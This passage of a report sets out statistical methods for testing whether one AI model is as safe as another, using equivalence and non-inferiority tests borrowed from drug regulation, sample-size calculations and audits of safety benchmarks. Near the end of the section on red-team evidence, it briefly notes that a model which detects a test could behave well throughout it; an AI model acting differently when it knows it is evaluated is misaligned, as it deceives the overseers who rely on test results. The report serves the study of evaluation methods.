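Suppose the new model's unsafe-response rate is 1 point higher than the reference model's, the standard error is 1 point and the margin is 3 points. The 90% interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, which is within the margin in both directions, so the models pass. If a smaller test gives the same 1-point difference with a standard error of 2 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, which extends beyond the margin, so the models fail. Small or noisy tests make it hard to establish equivalence, even though they make it easy to report "no significant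 difference".

A difference can also be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models became less safe when placed inside scaffolds, which are programs that split up tasks or let a model work through them in steps. Gringras publicly registered a margin of 2 points in either direction, then ran 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. With so much data, both drops were statistically significant, but they were also within the margin, so the scores still counted as equivalent.

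### What drug trials add

If "as safe as" means "not worse than", a tester needs only the half of the equivalence procedure called a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least the margin. The tester rejects this hypothesis if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase in unsafe answers is below the margin.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it uses such tests in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). When a good treatment already exists for a serious disease, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so the company compares its new drug with the existing one. The FDA normally uses a 95% confidence interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side and so is stricter than the 90% interval in TOST.

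The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole expected benefit over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that is worse by less than M1 must have at least some effect. M2 is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, and it can't exceed M1. For reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, the existing drug was streptokinase, which had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in earlier trials. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.1 points, became M1. Doctors would accept losing no more than half of that, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate larger than M2, and the drug reached the market.

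The FDA writes that success in such a trial will "only rarely" justify calling the new drug equivalent or similar to the old one, and its guidance excludes drug safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does include trials of "non-inferior safety", which aim to show that a new treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. These trials are medicine's closest counterpart to the not-worse reading of "as safe as". The draft asks for a 95% interval in equivalence trials too.

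The M1 method does not transfer well to AI. Suppose a model with its safety training removed gives unsafe answers to 80% of prompts, and the reference model to 22%. The benefit of safety training is 58 percentage points, and a margin that preserves half of it would let the new model give unsafe answers to 51% of prompts. The European Medicines Agency warns against this reasoning in medicine, because a treatment's large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable. A margin for AI safety has to be based on the harm that extra unsafe answers would do.

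### R1 and GPT-4o as an example

DeepSeek's figures for plain questions are detailed enough to try this out. The 1,120 questions drew about 282 unsafe answers from bare R1 and 246 from GPT-4o, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.252 × 0.748 / 1,120 + 0.220 × 0.780 / 1,120) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The 95% interval is therefore about −0.3 to 6.7 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, and R1 would count as "comparable" in OpenAI's usage. With a margin of 5 points, however, R1 fails the non-inferiority test, because it could plausibly be as much as 6.7 points worse. It also fails the equivalence test, because the 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to just over 6. The data show neither that R1 is less safe than GPT-4o nor that it is about as safe.

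This calculation makes two simplifications, which have opposite effects on the width of the interval. The first is to treat the samples as independent, although DeepSeek asked both models the same questions. Both models may fail a hard question, and such shared failures cancel out of the comparison. The standard error therefore depends on D, the share of questions on which one model gets a safe verdict and the other an unsafe one. It equals √((D − d²) / n), where n is the number of questions. D is unknown because DeepSeek's table gives only totals for each model, but the interval becomes narrower the more often the models fail on the same questions.

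The translated questions have the opposite effect. If a model always gives the same kind of answer in Chinese and in English, the English half adds no information and the effective sample size is 560. The effective size is probably between 560 and the full count, since models can behave differently in different languages.

| Assumption | 95% interval for R1 minus GPT-4o | Significant difference? | R1 non-inferior within 5 points? |
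|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 independent answers per model | −0.3 to 6.7 | No | No |
| Translations add nothing, so 560 per model | −1.8 to 8.2 | No | No |
| Same 1,120 questions, verdicts differ on 15% | 0.9 to 5.5 | Yes, R1 worse | No |
| Same 1,120 questions, verdicts differ on 8% | 1.6 to 4.8 | Yes, R1 worse | Yes |

In the last row, as with the scaffolds, R1 would be measurably worse than GPT-4o, but by less than the margin. If the verdicts differed on 8% of questions and the translations also added no information, the interval would widen again to about 0.9 to 5.5, and R1 would fail. DeepSeek could settle much of this by publishing the verdict on each question.

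The gap between bare R1 and GPT-4o is larger for illegal and criminal behaviour than it is overall. This category covers 11 of DeepSeek's 28 kinds of risk and has 440 questions. Bare R1 gave unsafe responses to 28.9% of them and GPT-4o to 22.5%. On the simplifying assumption that answers are independent, the 95% interval for this gap is about 0.6 to 12.2 points, so the difference is significant. On ethical questions, R1 did slightly better than GPT-4o. Checking four categories makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant difference by chance, so the finding about crime is only suggestive. Even so, the overall figure would be a poor guide for a buyer who cares most about crime.

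### Choosing a margin

The 5-point margin in the example is arbitrary, and the choice of margin can decide the result. Under the simplest assumption, R1 would have passed with a margin of 7 points. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) explains that the test's guarantee against a false claim of equivalence applies only to the chosen margin, which is often hard to defend.

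A tester must first decide whether to express the margin as a difference or a ratio. The two can give very different answers, depending on how often the reference model fails:

| Reference model's unsafe-response rate | Limit with a margin of 5 points | Limit with a margin of 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 90% |
| 22% | 27% | 33% |
| 1% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.15% |

Limiting the increase in failure rate to a fixed number of percentage points is far too generous when failures are rare, since it lets a rate of 0.1% grow about fiftyfold. Limiting the ratio of the two models' rates is too generous when failures are common, and the ratio is undefined if the reference model never fails. R1's rate on the plain questions was 1.15 times GPT-4o's, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.33, assuming independence. Because the interval's upper end is 1.33, R1 would pass with a limit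 of 1.5 and fail with 1.25. A tester can avoid the worst results of both methods by requiring the new model to meet both kinds of limit.

The FDA had to make a similar change for heart-attack drugs. As care improved and fewer patients died, a margin in percentage points no longer matched the benefit a drug could offer, so the agency switched to ratios. For tenecteplase, the trial had to show that the death rate was less than 1.14 times the rate for patients on an existing drug. The upper confidence limit for the ratio was 1.104, and the drug was approved. Unsafe-response rates can also fall between model generations, and if they do, an AI developer that keeps the same margin in percentage points will gradually loosen its standard.

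The margin should also depend on the severity of the harm. Suppose a model receives a million requests like those in a test. A 5-point margin permits 50,000 extra unsafe answers. A developer might reasonably accept 50,000 crude jokes in return for fewer false refusals, but even one answer with working instructions for a biological weapon may be too many. A sensible comparison therefore sets a separate margin for each kind of harm and doesn't let an improvement on jokes offset a decline on weapons.

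Regulators disagree somewhat about such trade-offs. The FDA says a larger loss of effectiveness may be justified if the new drug has another important advantage, such as better safety. The European Medicines Agency won't let a company set a wider margin at the planning stage based on an assumed advantage. It wants the company to demonstrate the advantage and then weigh it against the loss. The European approach seems better suited to AI, where a developer could easily promise that a more permissive model will be more helpful and never measure whether it is.

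For the gravest harms, an acceptable margin may be so small that no affordable test could show that a model meets it. (The next section covers how many prompts are needed.) The European Medicines Agency says that companies in this position should admit they can't demonstrate the claim, rather than pick an "arbitrary achievable margin". An AI developer could likewise say that it found no increase in weapons-related answers, but that its tests were too small to rule out an increase that matters.

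### Does the margin have to come first?

The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages companies from choosing or changing a margin after seeing results, because they can rarely prove that the results didn't influence the choice. DeepSeek, for example, could look at the interval for R1, then choose a margin of 7 points and claim that R1 met it.

*What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) argues that a test can be valid without a margin fixed in advance, provided that researchers are honest about the potential for bias. It also argues that fixing a margin early doesn't make it a good one, since a lenient margin makes success almost certain no matter when researchers choose it. Researchers who didn't set a margin beforehand can report the confidence interval and let readers apply their own margin.

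*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) follows something like this advice. For each comparison that found no clear effect, it gives the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would have succeeded, and calls these figures "exclusion bounds" rather than evidence of equivalence. One comparison with 33 cases could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper treats it as inconclusive. DeepSeek could have given readers more information than "comparable" does by writing that, on the simple assumption of independent answers, its results on plain questions rule out R1 being more than about 7 points worse than GPT-4o (bare or filtered, whichever it tested).

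A developer planning a release can write down, before seeing the scores, how large a drop would worry it. It already knows which model it will compare against and which tests it will run, so it has little excuse for waiting.

### A grading scale with wide bands

One widely available safety benchmark does publish a numerical definition of "similar". Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the benchmark AILuminate, which the industry association MLCommons runs. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the benchmark's rules, and its grade usually depends on that score divided by a reference score:

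| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | No more than 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

MLCommons bases its reference score on small models with relatively open weights. It takes the two that do best and uses the worse of their scores. Ghosh and colleagues describe a "Good" system as one with a "similar score and performance relative to reference".

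Two systems graded "Good" can have quite different violation rates. If the reference rate is 2%, one system could have a rate of 1.1% and the other 2.9%, which is more than two and a half times as high. In the extreme case, the difference approaches threefold. MLCommons says that its official test uses 12,000 private prompts, so the systems at 1.1% and 2.9% would give about 132 and 348 violating answers, a difference that an ordinary significance test would easily detect.

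The same problem arises whenever people compare several models with a common reference. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025), a comparison of models used in chemistry, notes that practical equivalence is not transitive, so two models can each be equivalent to a third and still differ from each other by more than the allowed amount. The consequences for a long series of releases come up later in the report.

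AILuminate's "Good" band also depends on which system is the reference. A model with 0.55 times the reference's violations is "Good", but if that model were the reference instead, the other system would have 1.82 times its violations and be only "Fair". The European Medicines Agency avoids this for ratios by making the lower limit the inverse of the upper one, such as about 0.67 and 1.5.

These are weaknesses only if someone uses the grades to claim that two models are equally safe. Ghosh and colleagues designed the scale to give non-experts a quick answer to questions such as whether to buy a system. They acknowledge that the automatic evaluator's errors can leave a result uncertain by several grades. They also expect the reference to improve over time, so a "Good" from one year may not mean the same as a "Good" from another.

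### Tests that every model passes

A narrow interval inside a well-chosen margin can still be worthless if the test couldn't have revealed a difference between the models. For example, when a tester asks two models only harmless questions about cooking, both will give almost no unsafe responses and will pass any equivalence test.

Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to reveal a difference between treatments. Since 1985, US regulations have required researchers to assess whether a trial that finds two drugs similar could have detected a difference, because the similarity "can mean either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The FDA gives depression and anxiety as examples of conditions where even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo.

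DeepSeek's results on six public benchmarks show how insensitive tests can make two models look closer in safety than they are. On five of the benchmarks, nearly every model scored above 90 out of 100 for safety, and R1 and GPT-4o both averaged 96.1. On the sixth, HarmBench, GPT-4o scored 72.7 and R1 without filters scored 35.0, or 58.0 with its chain of thought hidden. Using the 35.0 score, the gap is nearly 38 points on HarmBench but only about 6 when all six benchmarks are averaged. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score mainly to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. That may make the gap less alarming, but HarmBench still provided almost all the information about how the two models differ.

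AILuminate's ordinary prompts may have a similar limitation for the strongest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, and that every model tested became less safe when prompts included jailbreak attempts. Models that look alike on ordinary prompts may differ under attack, as R1 and GPT-4o did in DeepSeek's jailbreak test.

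Careless measurement also makes models look more alike than they are. The FDA warns that sloppiness, which tends to make a good drug fail an ordinary trial, can make a bad drug pass a non-inferiority trial. Under the judge formula given earlier, a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers from both models and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable ones will shrink a true gap of 10 points to 6. Running more prompts won't help, because the interval will narrow around 6 points instead of 10.

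AI testers can use a trial design that is often unethical in medicine. The European Medicines Agency considers a three-way trial, which compares two treatments and a placebo, the best design scientifically, but it often can't be used ethically because some patients go without an effective treatment. In AI testing, a model with its refusals removed can serve as the placebo. If the benchmark and judge can't clearly separate that model from the reference model, they also can't show that the new model is as safe as the reference. Adding a model known to be slightly less safe than the reference would be a harder and more useful check.

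### Bayesian answers

Bayesian methods estimate how likely it is that the new model is worse, which many readers want to know and the tests so far don't measure directly. The tester starts with a prior, which describes the unsafe-response rates that are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for comparing models on small samples, where the usual formulas can be badly wrong. If two models each pass all of 100 prompts, the standard-error formula used above gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved the models identical.

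Under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, there is about a 96% probability that R1 is less safe than GPT-4o on questions like DeepSeek's, and about a 16% probability that it is less safe by more than 5 points. This again treats the answers as independent. A buyer might find those two numbers more useful than "not significant", and they come from the same data. A margin is still needed, because someone has to decide whether 5 points matters and whether a 16% chance of exceeding it is too high.

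Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, distinguishes such intervals from Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference at all" and "some difference". Bayes factors are less useful here because two different AI models almost certainly differ at least slightly, and the practical question is by how much.

### Formal tests in AI research

Researchers have begun to use equivalence tests on AI systems, but seldom to compare one developer's model with another's. Gringras compared each model with itself under different scaffolds. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested whether speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft text for it to check makes the larger model's answers less safe. With a margin of 3 points, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were capability tests in which scores were at the ceiling and the observed difference was exactly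 zero, and the interval formula fails in such cases.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared different models, but not on safety. It ran equivalence tests on all 28 pairs of eight models that had scored at the ceiling of a 62-question test. It set the margin at 5 points and repeated the tests at 3 and 7 to show whether the conclusion depended on the margin. Developers could easily test several margins too, but when models score at the ceiling, they also need separate evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the test can detect a real difference between models.

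*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) first looks for pairs of models whose answers are equally severe both on average and in the worst tenth of cases, then tests whether their most extreme answers still follow different patterns. A safety comparison could use the same order.

Developers often say that compressing a model, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run, loses almost nothing, but formal tests of such claims are rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, release reports and software documentation. None came with a margin stated in advance or the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. These claims concern accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to safety.

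Singh also examined public results for 1,707 pairings of a model and a task. Among these, 145 compressed models had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 128 of them got a different set of questions right. Two models can likewise have the same unsafe-response rate and fail on different prompts. They would pass an equivalence test on the rates, but a hospital or school that depends on particular prompts might find that the new model fails on ones the old model handled reliably.

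Pooling can also hide differences between models. Gringras's third scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. On questions testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If the average change had been near zero, an equivalence test on it could have passed even though both models had changed a lot. Gringras concludes that testers need to check each configuration separately, which makes the number of tests grow quickly.

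## How many tests does it take?

Checking every configuration separately takes many prompts because each check needs its own set. The size of each set depends mostly on how often the models fail and how narrow the margin is. It also depends on power, the probability that a test will show two models to be close enough when they are. Planners commonly aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance that a model that is close enough will fail the test.

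### The basic calculation

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review written for medical researchers, gives a formula for comparing two groups that have the same true rate of some event. For two AI models answering separate sets of independent prompts, it becomes

n = 2 × P × (1 − P) × (1.645 + z)² / Δ²

where n is the number of prompts per model, P is the unsafe-response rate that both models share, and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from running a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z depends on the power.

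Suppose both models give unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and the margin is 1 percentage point. A non-inferiority test with a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power then needs 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.01², or about 2,400 prompts per model.

An equivalence test needs about 3,400. It can fail if chance makes the new model look either too much worse or too much better. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, the tester has to hold each risk to 10%, which raises z to 1.282. For an equivalence trial with an 85% success rate and a 10-point margin, the formula gives 219 patients per group, which matches a worked example from UC Davis Health.

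These counts are approximate. For a non-inferiority trial with 90% survival and a 5-point margin, the formula gives 445 patients per group, while the planning program described in *artbin* uses a different test and gives 457. Sealed Envelope warns in *Power (sample size) calculators* that such approximations may not suit small samples.

Tests much smaller than this are unlikely to show that two models are similarly safe. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. At a 2% unsafe-response rate and a 1-point margin, two equally safe models would pass a non-inferiority test of that size about 31% of the time. They would almost never pass an equivalence test, because the 90% confidence interval would typically extend 1.4 points either side of the measured difference.

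The formula also assumes that the models are equally safe. If the new model is half a point worse, it is still within the margin, but the tester has only half a point of room and needs about 10,900 prompts. If it is half a point better, about 950 are enough to show non-inferiority. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, notes that planners usually assume equal effects and that the required sample size falls considerably when the new treatment is slightly better. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, warns that optimistic planning most often fails in the opposite case, when the true difference is close to the margin.

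A non-inferiority test needs about 1,080 independent questions per model, given GPT-4o's unsafe-response rate of 22%, a 5-point margin and the FDA's stricter 95% interval. DeepSeek's test of R1 had 1,120 questions, which is nominally enough, but half were translations, so they weren't all independent.

### Giving both models the same prompts

A tester can often use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones and comparing their answers prompt by prompt, so that shared failures cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever possible, even for unrelated models, because they also tend to get the same questions wrong.

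If the true rates are equal, 2 × P × (1 − P) in the formula can be replaced with D, the share of prompts on which the two models' verdicts differ. Suppose each model fails on 2% of prompts, and half of those are prompts the other model also fails on. D is then 2%, and the non-inferiority count drops from about 2,400 to 1,240. If the models never fail on the same prompt, D is 4% and pairing doesn't reduce the count.

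Singh measured this disagreement between compressed language models and their originals. At the typical rate of disagreement, pairing cut the number of questions needed to about a quarter. A harder test can need fewer questions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the two versions typically disagreed on 14% of the questions, and Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 questions. On GPQA, a harder science test, they disagreed on only 4.8%, and Singh calculates that 749 questions are enough.

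Both of Singh's figures are too low for the stated 80% power. The calculation uses a z of 0.842, which is right for a one-sided test, but a two-sided equivalence test needs 1.282. With 0.842, two equally accurate models would pass only about 60% of the time. The corrected figures are about 3,000 for MMLU and 1,030 for GPQA.

The fourfold saving probably doesn't apply to safety comparisons between rival companies' models. A compressed model shares most of its failures with the original because it is nearly a copy, but models with different training data and safety policies may share far fewer. A developer can measure D in a small pilot run before deciding how many prompts to use.

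Miller also gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference, not to rule one out. In one example, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. A safety claim with a 1-point margin can easily require more than that, even with pairing.

### Prompts that repeat each other

The basic formula counts independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many prompts built from one template or the same request disguised in several ways. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

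Miller measured how much related questions increase the standard error in capability tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

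Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. To find how many prompts are needed, the tester multiplies the basic count by the design effect. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 more than triples the count when each family has 25 prompts.

For its exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, making about 1,200 prompts. If results on prompts from the same question had a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the full set gave about as much information as 180 independent prompts. When two models are compared on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the *differences* in their results. That correlation may be smaller if the models fail on the same questions.

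The table shows how these choices change the number of tests needed when the reference model is unsafe 2% of the time. The rows for related prompts assume separate sets of prompts for the two models.

| Design | Non-inferiority, prompts per model | Equivalence, prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts, 1-point margin | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| Same prompts for both, half of failures shared | 1,240 | 1,710 |
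| Families of 10 prompts, correlation 0.1 | 4,600 | 6,400 |
| Families of 25 prompts, correlation 0.1 | 8,200 | 11,400 |
| Independent prompts, half-point margin | 9,700 | 13,400 |
| New model truly half a point worse, 1-point margin | 10,900 | 10,900 |

### Asking the same question again

A language model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so a tester can also collect several answers to each prompt. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from randomness in the answers. Averaging K answers per prompt divides only the second part by K.

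Repeated answers help more when failures are spread across many prompts than when they are concentrated in a few. If a model has a 2% chance of failing each time it answers any prompt, ten answers to each of 240 prompts are as good as one answer to each of 2,400. But if it always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, repeated answers add nothing. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

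Repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as separate prompts, because they are correlated, as answers to near-duplicate prompts are. Miller also advises against making answers more consistent by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random they are. In one of Miller's examples, lowering it tripled the part of the variance that collecting more answers per prompt can't reduce. A simpler objection for safety tests is that customers may not use the model at that temperature.

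### When failures are rare

If two models have low enough failure rates, both may pass every prompt in a test, but this only puts an upper limit on each model's failure rate. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. A model that passes 520 prompts without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate near 0.6%, or about one failure in every 174 prompts.

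If two models each pass all 520 prompts, one could still be far less safe than the other. A model that fails once in 200 prompts on average has about a 7% chance of passing them all. That model fails fifty times as often as one that fails once in 10,000, which will nearly always pass them all.

Rare harms generally call for a margin expressed as a ratio, and here the number of violations matters more than the number of prompts. With x violations from each model, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(2/x). To show with 80% power that the new model's rate is less than 1.5 times the reference model's, when the two are really equal, a tester needs

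x = 2 × 6.18 / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 75 violations per model.

Observing about 75 violations per model takes about 7,500 prompts per model if one prompt in 100 produces a violation, and about 750,000 if one in 10,000 does. An equivalence test that also rules out a ratio of violation rates below 0.67 needs about 104 violations per model, which takes just over a million prompts per model at the lower rate.

(At a 2% rate, a ratio of 1.5 is the same limit as a margin of 1 point, yet this method gives about 3,700 prompts instead of 2,400. Both formulas are approximations, and they diverge when the margin is large compared with the rate. A developer planning a real test would do better to simulate it.)

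A large company can run 750,000 prompts through a model, but writing that many prompts that are really different from one another is much harder. A tester can reach 75 violations sooner by choosing prompts that the models often fail on, but the result then applies to those prompts, and the ratio may be different on ordinary ones.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result with no failures should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

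Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio near 1 means the result is almost equally likely at either rate, so it is hardly evidence. For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, Λ is about 0.07, and someone who began with even odds should put the chance of the elevated rate at about 7%. For an elevated rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the same person should still put the chance at about 43%. In the second case, we would expect the model to fail about once in 2,000 prompts at the acceptable rate and once in 1,000 at the elevated one, so 520 passes don't distinguish the two rates well.

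Kaur turns this into the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds of the elevated rate by a chosen factor:

| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the developer needs the hundredfold reduction.

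Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds that a model has an elevated rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Nobody knows whether requests for help with biological weapons, for example, fall below that threshold, and Kaur doesn't claim that they do. The budget is also an assumption, and a company that ran a million independent prompts could lower the threshold tenfold.

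Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, and points out that when testing for a 1% failure rate, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one. This is correct but easy to misread. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for a lower rate, though weaker evidence than no failures. When testing for a 0.1% rate, a single failure is instead evidence for that rate over a lower one, and it is stronger evidence than no failures would be for the lower rate.

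These calculations are about one model, and comparing two is harder. If the developer already knows the reference model's rate well, they can use Kaur's ratio to check whether the new model is likely to be twice as bad. If the reference model's rate is also uncertain, they need many more prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% in one model to 0.5% in the other with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the power is 22.6%. Kaur examined eight well-known test sets, and none was large enough to reach 80%, although one of them measures false refusals and wasn't meant for this purpose.

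### Better tests instead of bigger ones

A tester can also get more evidence from a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, none of them producing harm, to lower the odds as much.

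To interpret a failed campaign, the tester needs to know how often the method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe and how often it succeeds against one known to be acceptable. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Kaur says that developers routinely build models that could serve as the unsafe example but almost never report the success rate against them.

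The tester also has to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh program that has no information from the earlier attempt.

All of Kaur's limits assume that the trials are approximately independent and that each has the same chance of producing harm. Near-duplicate prompts make a result with no failures more likely, whatever the true failure rate. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 270 independent prompts, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of roughly 1.1% on the failure rate instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A model that detects a test could violate independence more severely.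 If it decides once to behave well throughout the test, thousands of answers may reflect that single decision.

### Passing in every category

A developer that claims its model is as safe as another in every category of harm has to pass a separate test for each category. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, report a result for each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories as well as an overall grade. If each of 12 non-inferiority tests has 80% power and their results are independent, a model that is truly as safe in all 12 categories will pass every test only about 7% of the time (0.8^12). The chance is higher if results in different categories tend to rise and fall together, but it can't exceed 80%.

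To have an 80% chance of passing all 12 categories, the developer needs about 98% power in each. At a 2% unsafe-response rate with a 1-point margin, that takes about 5,500 independent prompts per category, or roughly 65,000 per model. AILuminate's official test uses 12,000 prompts. An even split would put 1,000 in each category, giving about 48% power per category and almost no chance of passing all 12.

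Requiring the new model to pass in every category protects against false claims. If it is worse by the full margin in even one category, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The protection disappears if the developer runs 12 tests and advertises only the ones the model passed. A model that was worse by the full margin in all 12 would pass at least one about 46% of the time.

The same calculation applies to critics who search for declines. If two models are equally safe in all 12 categories, one-sided tests at the 5% level will find a significant decline in at least one category about 46% of the time. A significant decline in only one category is therefore a reason to retest it with new prompts.

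### What the audits found

Most benchmark authors don't publish the information that these calculations need. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% drew any questions at random from a defined set. The sample-size formulas assume random sampling, so anyone who calculates an interval from the other benchmarks also needs to argue that the questions are representative.

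Safety benchmarks seem no better. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without a confidence interval. Almost all the benchmarks' authors (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues caution that their counts show general trends and are not precise.

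Small samples are common too. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, a typical model's score had a standard error of 2.3 points on about 150 jailbreak prompts and 4.0 points on 100 decisions that tested for misalignment. If two models had the same jailbreak score, with independent errors of that size, the 90% interval for the difference would extend more than 5 points either side of zero. For the misalignment test, it would extend about 9 points.

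Singh's audit of 16 claims about compressed models is somewhat more encouraging. Five claims gave too little information to check. Ten of the other 11 used enough questions for a 2-point margin, though by the formula that understates the number needed. The public record as a whole looked worse, because in 1,207 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the data could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor show a difference.

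In a preliminary review of nine release reports from major developers, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. The newest report dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't show whether reporting has improved since. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collected published results for 635 benchmarks of all kinds, found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information sought. Scores were usually reported, but details needed to reproduce or compare them were often missing.

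Exact counts don't always show how often a model gives harmful answers. In Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur cites, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that draw such a response. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer from the card, and individual answers are what users receive.

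Readers can sometimes estimate a sample size that a report leaves out. In its August 2026 report, OpenAI found no significant difference between unsafe-response rates of 5.7% and 9.4% on extremism. If it used an ordinary two-sample test at the 5% level on independent answers, it had at most about 390 prompts per model, because that gap would have been significant in a larger test. Showing non-inferiority even within 3 percentage points takes about 740 prompts per model when the reference rate is 5.7%.

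## Which benchmarks should count, and who chooses them?

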